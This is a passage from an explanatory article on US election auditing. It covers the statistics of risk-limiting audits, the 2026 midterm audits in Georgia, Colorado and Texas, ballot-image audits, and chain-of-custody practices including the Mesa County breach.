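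The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Markov method, adds a small adjustment. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes from Berkeley, explains that without it a single two-vote error in the sample would force a full hand count, even in a landslide. Auditors avoid this by pretending that the largest possible error is slightly bigger than it is. They multiply it by an "error inflator", γ, usually 1.03905. If the sample has no discrepancies, they can stop at the first whole number *n* for which

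*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − μ/2γ).

With a 5% risk limit and a 10% margin, μ/2γ is 0.1/2.0781, or 0.0481. The formula gives −2.996/−0.0493, which is 60.7, so the auditors need 61 ballots. With a 2% margin, it gives −2.996/−0.00967, or 309.8, so they need 310.

An error that made the reported margin too large is called an overstatement. With this value of γ, a two-vote overstatement adds five times as many ballots to the sample as a one-vote overstatement. One-vote overstatements happen in honest counts, for example when a scanner misses a faint mark for the loser. Two-vote overstatements should be very rare, because a working scanner doesn't give one candidate's vote to another. Errors in the other direction, called understatements, reduce the number of ballots needed, but by less than overstatements of the same size increase it.

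The table gives the number of ballots auditors examine in a two-candidate contest with a 5% risk limit and no invalid votes. The polling figures are averages, and the comparison figures are the numbers at which the auditors can stop.

| Reported result | Polling (BRAVO) | Comparison, no discrepancy | One one-vote overstatement | One two-vote overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 150 | 30 | 37 | 63 |
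| 55–45 | about 610 | 61 | 75 | 128 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | 310 | 378 | 650 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | 622 | 758 | 1,302 |

Halving the margin roughly doubles the number of ballots that auditors must check in a comparison audit and quadruples the number in a ballot-polling audit. Comparison audits are therefore most useful in close contests, which people are also most likely to dispute.

Lindeman and Stark describe a complete audit of this kind from Merced County, California, in November 2011. In the city's mayoral contest, the leading candidate was ahead by 194 votes. The county's voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so the county scanned all 7,120 again, and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, interpreted the images with software he had written. His totals were slightly higher than the official ones but showed the same winners. The auditors put his readings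 online before the draw so that anyone could check that nobody changed them later. Four people each supplied two digits of the seed. The auditors then read 198 ballots, all of which matched Wang's readings, and confirmed the winners of the mayoral and council contests at a 10% risk limit.

Wang's count and the official count had the same winners, so confirming Wang's count also confirmed the official outcome. Doing so didn't show that the official machines had read every ballot correctly.

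Election workers can create a record for each ballot without a scanner. In Denmark, they sort ballots by hand into a pile for each candidate, and the label on a pile serves as the record for every ballot in it. Mohanty and colleagues propose doing the same with the slips from India's voting machines. Sorting is practical there because an Indian ballot has only one contest, while many American ballots have dozens.

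### Comparing whole batches

Many offices can't match records to individual ballots but do have machine totals for each batch, such as a precinct. They can use batch comparison, in which auditors draw batches at random, hand-count every ballot in them and compare the results with the machine totals. *Auditing a collection of races simultaneously* (2009) bases each batch's chance of selection on how much error it could contain, so auditors are more likely to draw a large batch than a small one.

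Batch comparison requires auditors to read far more ballots than ballot comparison does. Lindeman and Stark observe that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 random ballots as from 100 entire precincts. This is because an attacker could concentrate the false votes in a few batches, and counting thousands of ballots in other batches does little to rule that out. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, cite estimates for a statewide contest in Connecticut with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit. Batch comparison would take more than 500,000 ballot readings, over a quarter of the ballots cast there in 2024. Ballot comparison would take about 1,200, roughly twice the minimum in the table.

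Still, batch comparison requires little new equipment and resembles the audits that California and New York already conduct. In a small contest or one with a wide margin, the extra counting may be easier than matching thousands of records to individual sheets of paper.

### Other voting systems

*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) showed that many elections that use rankings, several seats or a two-thirds threshold can be audited in the same way, by checking whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half. These elections had once seemed to need their own mathematics. The method is called SHANGRLA, an abbreviation of the paper's title.

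To check whether Alice beat Bob, the auditors assign 1 to each ballot for Alice, 0 to each ballot for Bob, and ½ to every other ballot. Suppose 10,000 people voted, 4,000 for Alice and 3,500 for Bob. The total is 4,000 + 0 + 1,250 = 5,250, so the average is 0.525. Alice beat Bob if and only if the average is above one half.

Other election rules need different ballot values. If Alice must win more than two-thirds of the valid votes, a ballot for her is worth ¾, a ballot for anyone else is worth 0, and an invalid ballot is worth ½. The average is exactly one half when she has exactly two-thirds of the valid votes, so she wins only if the average is above one half. In a contest where voters give each candidate up to 3 points, a ballot with *a* points for Alice and *b* for Bob is worth (*a* − *b* + 3)/6.

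In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice. Auditors use a set of two-way comparisons from *RAIRE* (2019) that together guarantee that the reported winner won. For example, if more ballots rank Alice first than mention Bob at all, Bob can't have beaten her. San Francisco tested SHANGRLA on an instant-runoff contest in November 2019.

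An audit may need to confirm many such averages. A contest for three seats with eight candidates has 15 pairs of a winner and a loser, and the auditors test one statement about each pair. The chance of confirming a wrong outcome stays at or below the risk limit, even though testing more statements usually makes a mistake more likely. If the outcome is wrong, at least one statement is false, and the auditors can confirm the outcome only if they accept all 15, including the false one. The chance that they accept that statement is at most the risk limit.

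Mohanty and colleagues apply similar logic to a whole parliament. India's lower house has 543 elected seats, so a majority is 272. If a party reportedly won 300, it fell short of a majority only if at least 29 of those results are wrong. Auditors can therefore combine weaker evidence from each constituency, which takes less work than confirming every local winner separately.

### An audit that learns as it goes

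BRAVO is the most efficient polling method when the reported vote shares are exactly right and, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), the auditors set no maximum sample size. But the reported shares are almost never exactly right, and BRAVO can perform badly when they aren't, even if the reported winner really won.

Suppose a candidate won with 60% of the vote, but the machines reported 70%. The multipliers are then 1.4 and 0.6, and the logarithm of *T* changes by an average of 0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6, or −0.002, per ballot. *T* tends to shrink, although the candidate won by 20 points. The gambler likewise has a favourable bet, but she stakes 40% of her money each time, and her losses outweigh her gains. The audit would probably end in an unnecessary full hand count. The risk limit still holds, but the extra work could delay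 the final result and make people suspicious.

In Stark's ALPHA method, the auditors update their estimate of the winner's share as they read ballots. Let *x* be the number that SHANGRLA assigns to the next ballot, with 1 as the largest possible value. Let η be the current estimate of the average and μ₀ the average that the remaining ballots would have in a tie. The auditors multiply *T* by

*x* η/μ₀ + (1 − *x*)(1 − η)/(1 − μ₀).

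If μ₀ is ½ and η always equals the reported share, this is BRAVO, where *x* = 1 gives 2*p*, *x* = 0 gives 2(1 − *p*), and *x* = ½ gives 1. The auditors can calculate η however they like as long as they use only the ballots they have already read. Similarly, a gambler may change her stake before seeing each card but not after, so the bets stay fair and Ville's inequality still applies.

In Stark's simulations, when the winner really had 60% of the vote but the machines reported 70%, ALPHA needed a few hundred ballots, while some BRAVO runs passed 10 million. When the report is accurate, ALPHA's flexibility makes it need more ballots than BRAVO. At a true and reported 51–49 split, ALPHA averaged between about 18,800 and 24,600 ballots, depending on how much weight it gave the reported share, compared with BRAVO's 14,930. The extra ballots are probably worth examining, since auditors can't know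 in advance how accurate the report is.

ALPHA also works for comparison audits, for batches, and for draws in which no ballot can come up twice. It helps in statewide contests too, where each county may draw its own sample. Suppose ten counties each find weak evidence, with *T* at 2. Auditors can multiply the ten values to get 1,024, which is very strong evidence. An older way of combining the same results would have found almost none. But auditors must repeat the calculation for every way the errors could be divided among the counties.

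### Counting only mismatches

In a comparison audit, it matters which candidate an error helped, and for some voting systems nobody knows how to work that out efficiently. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by checking only whether each sampled record differs from its ballot. The method requires a lower bound on the number of records that would have to be wrong for the outcome to be wrong. If the sample shows that the total number of mismatches is below that bound, the outcome is right.

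In a two-candidate contest, this number is half the margin in votes. It is harder to find when voters rank the candidates. In an instant-runoff example from the paper, 60 people vote, and Dee beats Ali by 30 to 26 in the final round. One wrong record is enough to change the winner, even though changing two in the final round would produce only a tie. If one ballot changes in the first round, Bob is eliminated instead of Cal, Dee is eliminated in the next round, and Ali wins.

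The method made possible what Ek and colleagues believe is the first efficient RLA for a contest with more than two seats under the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank candidates. Ek and colleagues simulated audits of five contests from Scotland's 2022 council elections. In Greater Pollok, a Glasgow ward with four seats and 8,869 ballots, at least 161 records would have had to be wrong to change the outcome. The simulated audits needed an average of 168 ballots if no records were wrong and 349 if 0.3% were wrong. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) extends RLAs to another version of this voting system.

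The drawback of checking only whether each machine record matches its paper ballot is that a harmless mismatch counts as much as a stolen vote. In a contest with 50,000 ballots, where 1% of the records would have to be wrong to change the winner, auditors need to check about 312 ballots if they find no mismatches. If 0.1% of the records are wrong, they need 484. If 1% are wrong, they need about 47,000, nearly all of them, even when the errors favour the loser. However, a match between record and paper is much easier to explain to a suspicious voter than a weighted sum of overstatements, and the extra work is small when the scanner is accurate.

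### Finding ballots and counting batches

For ballot comparison, auditors must be able to find the ballot that matches a given record. This is hard when voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, because the ballots fall into a bin in no particular order, which protects the voters' privacy. Some scanners print a random identifier on each ballot, but auditors would have to look through half the batch on average to find a given identifier.

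Fuller and colleagues reverse the order of the search with direct ballot selection, in which auditors draw a paper ballot at random from the stack, read its identifier and look up the matching record in the computer file. The lookup takes seconds.

Reversing the order creates a vulnerability. An attacker could print the same identifier on many ballots, so that all of them lead the auditors to one accurate record. The attacker could then fill the file with false records whose identifiers appear on no ballot, and the auditors would never look them up. The auditors therefore also check their sample for blank and repeated identifiers. If duplicates are common enough to hide a false outcome, a moderate sample will probably contain two ballots with the same identifier, just as two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

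The number of ballots needed to test for duplicates grows with the square root of the number cast, so direct selection loses some of its advantage in very large states. For a Connecticut contest with a 1% margin, direct selection requires 55% fewer ballots than the leading polling methods. In a typical congressional district, with 354,000 ballots, it requires over 77% fewer for margins between 0.5% and 1%. Polling is still simpler for wide margins. Both methods start with the same random draw of paper, so an election office can choose between them after it sees the result.

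The other new technique in the same paper reduces the work of making the manifest. If the manifest is wrong by about as much as the margin, the risk limit no longer holds, so the usual advice is to count the ballots in every batch by hand. In Fuller and colleagues' model, this counting takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. People can end up handling millions of ballots before an audit in which they read only a few hundred votes.

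To make a statistical manifest, officials first estimate the size of each batch to within about 10% by weighing it or measuring the stack. They check the scanner's more exact figures against these estimates, which rules out large errors. Then they hand-count a random sample of batches to test whether the remaining errors are small enough. The risk limit includes the chance that this test is wrong. In a model of a California contest with a 3% margin, this method cuts the total time by a factor of about 438 for ballot comparison, 27 for polling and 10 for direct selection. A real office could lose some of these savings to slow retrieval or badly labelled boxes.

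## Risk-limiting audits in practice and what they leave unproved

### The audits of November 2026

Georgia audited the November 2026 midterms by batch comparison, the method that requires the most hand counting. On 12 November, randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the audit's random seed, as WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported. Over the next six days, auditors hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, about 1,750 per batch. They applied a 5% risk limit to 20 contests and confirmed the reported results, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Tagami's *It's official* (2026) reported on 21 November that Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger had certified the results, so the audit ended before certification, when it could still have changed a result.

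The 99.98% match rate in the headline counts each contest checked on each ballot as one comparison. The auditors made 1,539,171 comparisons, so about 300 didn't match, which officials considered normal for a hand count. One misread ballot changes a margin by at most two votes, so errors at that rate would move a typical margin by no more than 0.04 percentage points. Because the auditors compared batch totals, opposite errors in the same batch could cancel out unnoticed, but those wouldn't affect the margin. A match rate can confirm a winner only when it is compared with the margin, and 99.98% would not be high enough to confirm the winner of a contest decided by 0.03 points.

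Between 2020 and 2025, Georgia ran one risk-limiting audit per statewide election. WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that a new state law extended the audits to the US Senate contest, the four top state offices, one more state office drawn at random and all 14 congressional seats. In 2024, auditors counted 442 batches for the presidential contest alone, and 381 of them matched the machine totals exactly, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Auditing the 20 contests under the new law took only 158 more batches, partly because auditors could check the same batch for several contests.

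Colorado, which ran the first statewide RLA in 2017, found no discrepancies in its audit of the 2026 midterms. The Secretary of State announced the result on 19 November, six days before the deadline for counties to certify, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

Texas held its first mandatory statewide RLA on the US Senate contest. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reported that the Democrat, James Talarico, had beaten the Republican, Ken Paxton, by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. The Texas Election Code's section *Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) required every county to take part, and its section *Publication of Results* (2026) gives the secretary of state three days after the audit ends to post the result online. By early December, no news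 outlet seems to have reported that result. Nothing probably went wrong, since a failed audit of such a lopsided contest would have been major news, but the audit can't reassure people who never hear its result.

In its pilot audits, Texas had polled individual ballots. At a 12-point margin and a 5% risk limit, the BRAVO rule needs about 420 ballots on average out of roughly 10 million in this contest, or fewer than two for each of the state's 254 counties. Radcliffe quotes two critics on the right who wanted a count of every ballot. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless", and the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit".

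The small sample is their weakest argument, since a 12-point margin doesn't require a larger one. A full hand count also introduces errors. In February 2026, staff and volunteers in Tarrant County, Texas, hand-counted about 95,000 ballots from a state Senate runoff, and participants told KERA News (2026) that the only errors they found were the counters' own. The final hand totals all matched the machine counts, according to Tarrant County (2026). Logan also wanted an investigation into whether the voters were eligible, and she had found a real gap there, because risk-limiting audits don't check eligibility.

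### Which states and contests get an audit

By MIT Election Lab's count, seven states require RLAs and another 36 require traditional audits, in which officials usually hand-count a fixed share of the ballots, whatever the margin. Texas does this too. According to Verified Voting's *Texas Audit Laws*, each county counts the in-person votes from 1% of its early-voting locations and 1% of its election-day locations, or from three of each if that is more.

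Other organisations count differently. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* counts 16 RLA states because it includes those that conduct the audits without a legal requirement. In a survey of the 2024 election, just over two-thirds of states said they required a traditional hand-count audit, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026). Sources also disagree about which states require no audit. MIT Election Lab names only Nebraska, where officials conduct one anyway. Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database* says that Mississippi doesn't require audits, while MIT lists it as requiring a check of procedures. Under either description, Mississippi doesn't have to compare machine totals with paper. Louisiana couldn't fully make that comparison because it still uses voting machines that keep no paper record.

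An audit's name is also a poor guide to its legal force. By definition, an RLA must be able to correct a wrong outcome. But since 2025, Texas law has not required the audit to finish before certification, and Verified Voting notes that the statute doesn't specify whether the findings are binding. A full recount is possible, but the statute doesn't specify when officials must order one. Georgia's law sets out no procedure for handling discrepancies. Minnesota's traditional audit, by contrast, is binding and can lead to a full recount. If the machine count produced the wrong winner, a losing candidate might be better protected in Minnesota than in Texas.

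Even where RLAs are used, most contests on a ballot do not get one. Texas's RLA law covers only statewide contests, not those for the US House or the state legislature. The separate hand count in November added the race for chief justice of the state supreme court and one contest chosen by each county, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). Georgia's 20 audited contests included no state legislative seats, although Democrats took control of the state House in that election.

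An attacker could change the outcome of a local contest with the fewest votes. Auditing the contest for governor provides some evidence that the scanners worked, since they read the same sheets of paper, but malicious software could alter one contest and leave the rest alone. Auditing a random sample of the other contests would partly address this risk. If Georgia audited 10 of its 236 legislative seats, chosen by dice, the auditors would have only a 4% chance of picking a single stolen seat, but about a 60% chance of picking at least one if someone had stolen 20 to win control. Small contests also cost little to count in full, so expense is a weaker excuse for not auditing them than it is for statewide contests.

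### Voters and ballots outside the audit's reach

Logan asked for a "digital canvass" that would compare check-in lists and voting histories with other databases to verify citizenship and addresses. A risk-limiting audit makes none of these comparisons. Auditors sample ballots officials have already accepted, and once a ballot has been removed from its envelope, nobody can connect it to a voter.

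An RLA also can't restore valid mail ballots that officials rejected because the signatures didn't seem to match. As with deleted registrations, a flawless audit would confirm the winner among the remaining ballots.

Officials therefore have to check eligibility and signatures earlier, while the envelope or the poll book still shows who the voter is. Some places also check afterwards. In Florida, for example, local offices may compare registration records and the list of people credited with voting against the number of ballots cast. Matching records against outside databases, as Logan proposed, would find some real errors but also produce many false matches, as the program ELLY did when it flagged living voters in Georgia as dead. Even a correct match can't identify which ballot to remove. It can only help establish how many votes are in doubt, which a court can compare with the margin.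 In the Texas Senate contest, about 1.19 million illegal votes for Talarico would have been needed to account for his lead.

Missing ballots pose a similar problem. Auditors treat a ballot they can't find as a vote against the winner, but only if the manifest lists it. If workers lose a container before anyone records it, the random sample can't include its ballots. If someone slips extra ballots into a container, the manifest includes them and the auditors count them as genuine.

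*Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), a set of training slides from the Texas Secretary of State, lists two requirements for a risk-limiting audit: chain of custody and paper ballots that voters can verify. It also directs county officials to consult the poll list when they make the ballot manifest. If a container of ballots is lost, the poll list will have more voters than the manifest has ballots. Officials can defend a result without accounting for every ballot. If they can show that at most 40 ballots are missing, for example, those ballots can't have decided a contest with a margin of 500.

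### Printouts that voters didn't check

The second Texas requirement is harder to meet. Most Texas counties use ballot-marking devices for every voter, and so does Georgia at its polling places. In Georgia's June 2026 runoff, devices marked 97% of the ballots. Each printout lists the voter's choices in words and in a QR code, which people can't read, and the scanners counted from the code. News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026) reports that a 2024 law barred officials from using the codes for the official count after 1 July 2026, and that legislators planned a special session in June to deal with the problem.

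Replacing the code with readable text helps only if voters read it. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters notice altered printouts at a mock polling place in Ann Arbor public libraries, where 241 people voted. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over their printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Signs asking people to check made little difference. Spoken reminders worked better, and most participants caught the change if they also had a written list of their intended choices to compare with the printout.

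Such prompting would make an attack much harder to hide. In a county with 50,000 voters and a 1% margin, an attacker can change the outcome if about 250 altered votes go uncorrected. If 6.6% of affected voters notice and get a correct replacement, the attacker has to alter about 270 printouts, and some 18 people complain. If 70% do, the attacker has to alter more than 800, and nearly 600 people complain. Officials usually attribute such complaints to user error, but they couldn't plausibly explain nearly 600 of them that way.

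Philip Stark's main objection to Georgia's audits follows from how rarely voters check their printouts. When auditors hand-count the printouts, they test whether the scanners read them correctly. The risk limit holds for the outcome only if the printouts record what voters chose, and nobody has established that. On this view, Georgia's 5% limit applies to tabulation errors but doesn't cover the question of who won.

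Georgia's officials answer that hand-marked ballots are less reliable. In July 2026, Raffensperger cited an audit of ballot images to argue that a ballot is most likely to misstate the voter's intent "when that ballot has been marked by hand".

### Audits of ballot images

In an image audit, a second computer program reads the scanners' images of the ballots, and officials compare its results with the original count. Georgia's program reads the printed words instead of the QR code. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) covers all 1,111,856 ballots from the June runoff, in 91 contests. The audit found 23 discrepancies, all on hand-marked ballots, though devices had marked 1,079,408 of the total. At the rate found on hand-marked ballots, the office calculated, a presidential election with 5 million ballots would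 produce some 3,500 discrepancies.

The devices' perfect score is evidence against one kind of attack. If malicious software had changed the QR codes and left the words alone, the two readings would have differed. But the devices would also have scored perfectly if the software had changed both, because the audit compares two parts of the same printout. The test doesn't measure what the voter touched on the screen, so it doesn't answer Stark's objection.

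The comparison with hand-marked ballots is also less damning than the headline suggests. The 23 discrepancies came from about 32,400 ballots, a rate of 0.07%, and the projection of 3,500 assumes that every voter in the state marks a ballot by hand. Even if all 3,500 hurt the same candidate, they would shift the margin by at most 0.14 percentage points. A person can usually settle these discrepancies by looking at the faint or stray mark, because the voter made it. But if a device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, no one can tell from the paper that the name is wrong.

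The strength of image audits is that they can cover many contests. After the May 2026 primary, Georgia checked 1,785 contests this way, including the many local ones that no RLA covered. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) reports 159 discrepancies on 2,081,900 ballot cards and no changed outcomes. An audit like this should catch most honest mistakes, such as a misprogrammed scanner or an error in adding up the results.

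An image audit is much weaker against an attacker, because the voting system's own software creates the images. Someone who controls a scanner could alter an image to match the false count, and the second program would then read the altered image correctly. The software could also omit some images or duplicate others. An image audit therefore fails Rivest's test of software independence, even when the paper ballots in storage would pass it.

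Auditors can repair this weakness by drawing paper ballots at random and comparing them with the images, much as Merced County, California, did in 2011. Georgia's RLAs partly address it by checking the paper, but only for the contests they cover. Once auditors had established that the images matched the paper, they could use the images to audit every contest on the ballot. This would not make the printouts any more trustworthy.

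### Officials who audit themselves

*Auditing the Audits* (Griffiths, 2026) argues that election audits lack the independence expected in professional auditing. Griffiths, a former auditor, wrote the article for the Election Truth Alliance, a group that criticizes the audits of the 2024 presidential election in the swing states. Auditors of public companies need a licence, have to rotate between clients and answer to a national oversight board. Elections have no such profession or board, and in most places the officials who run an election also certify it. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) confirms that there is no national standard for election audits.

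Oltmann made a similar complaint in Texas, where he wanted officials to publish every chain-of-custody record. He questioned an election that Democrats had won, while the Alliance questions the checks on one that Trump won. People on both sides have an interest in doubting a loss, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

In 2022, Georgia law required an audit of one contest, and Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger chose his own race. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that it had the widest margin of any statewide race, 9.3 points, and that he declined to audit the much closer Senate contest. He had a partial excuse, because the Senate contest was going to a runoff and had no winner yet. Even so, the official who runs elections should not choose which contest is audited. The 2026 law removed most of this discretion by naming 19 of the contests and requiring the last to be chosen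 at random.

The best defence of self-auditing is that a proper RLA requires little trust in the auditors. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on the auditor's licence and reputation. In an RLA, anyone can recalculate which ballots the auditors should draw and when they may stop. Griffiths says election officials rarely widen their checks when they find discrepancies, but a proper RLA has to expand when the evidence is weak.

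That defence depends on how much access the public has. Texas opens its RLA to poll watchers, but for its separate hand count, Verified Voting found that the law admits candidates and their representatives without specifying whether they may check the marks on the ballots or whether the general public may attend. An observer who can't see the marks has to take the official's word for them, which is what Griffiths objects to.

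Handing audits to outsiders can make matters worse. The Movement Advancement Project refuses to use the word "audit" for the 2020 and 2021 reviews in states like Arizona, because partisan officials hired unqualified people who compromised the ballots and the machines. Some states involve both officials and outsiders. In New Mexico an independent auditor works with local officials, and Connecticut's secretary of state consults the University of Connecticut.

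Georgia hires outside organisations to audit its elections. VotingWorks, a nonprofit, ran the November 2026 audit, and the firm Enhanced Voting reviewed images of more than 1.5 million ballots a year earlier, according to WSB Radio's *Georgia Secretary of State says ballot audit confirms accuracy of November elections*. Raffensperger, the secretary of state, says in his office's *RLA, Ballot Image Audits of Special Election Confirm Election Outcome* that the state's audits "provide independent confirmation". That is fair for the counting, but his office commissioned VotingWorks and announced the findings itself. He had also told reporters before the November audit began, "I stand by the accuracy of the results," whereas an auditor with no stake in the answer would have waited. A cheap improvement would be for a body that the secretary of state can't hire or dismiss to check the manifests,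 repeat the calculations and publish the report.

Politics did more than design to make Georgia's 2026 audit believable, because a Republican official confirmed an election in which Democrats won every statewide constitutional office. The next secretary of state will be a Democrat and will oversee audits of contests in which fellow Democrats are defending seats.

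## Chain of custody for ballots and records

Every audit of paper ballots assumes that the ballots in storage are the ones voters cast. The evidence for this is the chain of custody, the record of who held the ballots and equipment, where and when. It relies mostly on tape, signatures and locked rooms, and many of the people who maintain it are volunteers or temporary staff with little training.

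### From the printer to the warehouse

Custody begins before voting because someone with spare official ballots could slip them into the count later. Verified Voting's *The Election Chain of Custody Blueprint* (2026), a guide written with two other organisations, collects examples from state law. Virginia requires one designated person to stay in the room while ballots are printing, and Georgia requires security paper with a visible watermark. Arizona officials send each polling place a sealed package marked with the number of ballots inside, and the poll worker in charge returns a receipt.

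The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Chain of Custody Best Practices* (2021) recommends recording every handover on a form that lists the items, seal numbers, date and time, and the names and signatures of at least two witnesses. In many places, the witnesses must belong to opposing parties. Texas trains its election workers never to leave ballots or computer drives with just one person, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Chain of Custody* (2024).

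A typical seal is a numbered strip of plastic, metal or tape that breaks when someone opens the container. Workers write its number in a log, and the next people to open the container check the seal's number against the log. An intruder who cuts the seal would need a replacement with the same number to hide the break.

When the polls close in Illinois, poll workers lock the ballot box or wrap it in filament tape, at least twice in each direction. They also put a signed label over the slot, placed so that nobody can remove it without breaking the tape. Two poll workers from different major parties then take the box to the counting centre by the most direct route. Indiana law describes a container with two locks. The court clerk keeps one key, and an election board member from another party keeps the other.

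After the count, workers reseal the ballots and store them. Federal law requires officials to keep the records of a federal election for 22 months. Some offices film the storage area. California requires a log of every entry to and exit from warehouses that hold ballot cards, but most states don't require access logs by law. The two-party rule also has exceptions. Vermont, for example, asks for officials of different parties "if possible" when workers move ballots from an outdoor ballot box.

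### How 5,000 added ballots would show up

Election workers count ballots and sign for them at handovers, so reconciling the counts can test a claim that someone added ballots. Suppose a video appears to show workers feeding 5,000 extra ballots into the scanners overnight in a county where about 200,000 people voted. The table uses invented numbers.

| Record | Honest count | With 5,000 ballots added |
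|---|---|---|
| Voters checked in at polling places | 142,380 | 142,380 |
| Mail ballot envelopes accepted | 57,900 | 57,900 |
| Provisional ballots accepted | 720 | 720 |
| Ballots expected | 201,000 | 201,000 |
| Ballots counted | 200,962 | 205,962 |
| Difference | 38 too few | 4,962 too many |

In the honest count, 31 people checked in and left without voting, and 7 mail voters returned an empty envelope, so there are 38 fewer ballots than recorded voters. The extra ballots turn this shortfall into a large surplus. The most likely innocent cause of a surplus is that staff scanned some batches twice. Officials can test that by counting the paper ballots, because scanning a ballot again doesn't create a second sheet. Spreading the extra ballots over 100 polling places wouldn't hide them, because each place would have about 50 too many, and poll workers are used to explaining gaps of one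 or two.

To make the totals agree, insiders would have to add 5,000 names to the poll books or the mail-ballot records. Each name would have to belong to a registered person who hadn't voted, and the public list of voters would then show that person as having voted. Fake entries would make up about 2.4% of the list, so a campaign that phoned 200 people chosen from it at random would reach an average of about five people who hadn't voted, and would have a 99% chance of reaching at least one.

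The insiders would also have to trust each other to stay silent. A plot across 100 polling places, involving two poll workers from different parties at each, would need at least 200 people. If each had a 2% chance of confessing, the chance of all staying silent would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. With only six people at a central warehouse, that chance would be 89%. Warehouses and counting centres therefore need stricter controls than any single polling place.

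Reconciliation can't detect a swap of equal numbers of ballots. If insiders replaced 5,000 genuine ballots with 5,000 false ones, the number of ballots would still match the records, but the margin could move by up to 10,000 votes. If the swap happened after scanning, the paper would disagree with correct machine totals. A risk-limiting audit might then lead to a full hand count that included the false ballots and replaced the right winner with the wrong one. Only the seals, logs and cameras protect against such a swap.

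### Compliance audits

A compliance audit checks that the paper ballots are complete and that officials kept them intact. *Best Practices*, a guide to post-election audits, treats ballot accounting and secure custody as prerequisites for auditing the votes. Many states conduct a related check called a procedural audit. According to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *How do post-election audits boost confidence in election results?*, it covers chain of custody, machine testing, and other procedures.

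To audit custody thoroughly, auditors would compare the number of ballots in each container with the poll book and the scanner's total, and the container's seal with the log. They would also compare the access log with the video and look for any access that appears in only one of them. They would then list the containers whose custody they could not confirm.

The auditors can then compare that list with the margin. Suppose a container of 400 ballots has an unexplained broken seal. If someone could only have added or removed ballots, at most 400 votes of the margin are in doubt. If someone could have replaced ballots, up to 800 votes are in doubt, because each replacement can change the margin by two. A winner who led by 5,000 votes is safe in either case, but replaced ballots could account for a lead of 600 unless other evidence, such as a totals tape signed on election night, shows what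 the container held.

This calculation is more useful than calling custody "broken" or "unbroken". A county can still prove its result if one signature is missing, and a complete set of signatures doesn't prove much if people signed without looking in the boxes.

### Seals and boxes that nobody checks

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission writes that seals give the recipient confidence that nobody tampered with the contents, "as can best be determined by a visual inspection". A skilled attacker may get past such an inspection. In a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines, Andrew Appel, the Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *Evidence-Based Elections*, showed that he could remove the seals and put them back without visible damage.

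More often, someone forgets a seal or doesn't check it. In Milwaukee in November 2024, an election observer noticed that a tabulator wasn't properly sealed. Officials checked the machine's internal log for tampering, then reset every tabulator in the building and counted the ballots again. Verified Voting cites the case as an example of one safeguard making up for the failure of another. But the repeat count also delayed the results from a large Democratic city in a swing state, and late changes in the lead make people more likely to suspect fraud.

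Some chain-of-custody failures can't be found by comparing totals. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that a California county had found ballots from its previous election in a locked drop box. Nobody had logged them as received, so the number of accepted envelopes still matched the number of ballots counted. In the records, the missing ballots looked the same as ballots that voters had never returned. The county has since adopted a "lock out, tag out" procedure for its drop boxes.

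### The insider in Mesa County

Most custody rules rely on the person in charge being willing to follow them. In 2021, Tina Peters, the elected clerk responsible for election equipment in Mesa County, Colorado, used a technician's access credentials to bring an unauthorised person into the secure area. Her office had arranged for the security cameras to be off, and the visitor copied the hard drives of the computer that managed the county's elections. Copies of the drives and some of the passwords later appeared online. The state barred the county from using the equipment again, and a jury convicted Peters in 2024.

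The access system had recorded the technician's badge, so the log was complete but false. Requiring a second official from another party, with a separate key, would have made the visit much harder to arrange.

Nobody has shown that the breach changed a vote, but activists used the copied drives to publish technical reports alleging that software had manipulated the county's results. The district attorney, a Republican, investigated the main allegation and traced it to steps the clerk's own staff had taken during the count. The reports' analysis was false, but it looked more authoritative because it used genuine data from the breach.

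### Clerical gaps in Fulton County

Fulton County, Georgia, kept poor records of the 2020 election. *Fulton County's Battle for Ballots* (Bower, 2026) examines how an FBI agent used gaps in those records to obtain a search warrant.

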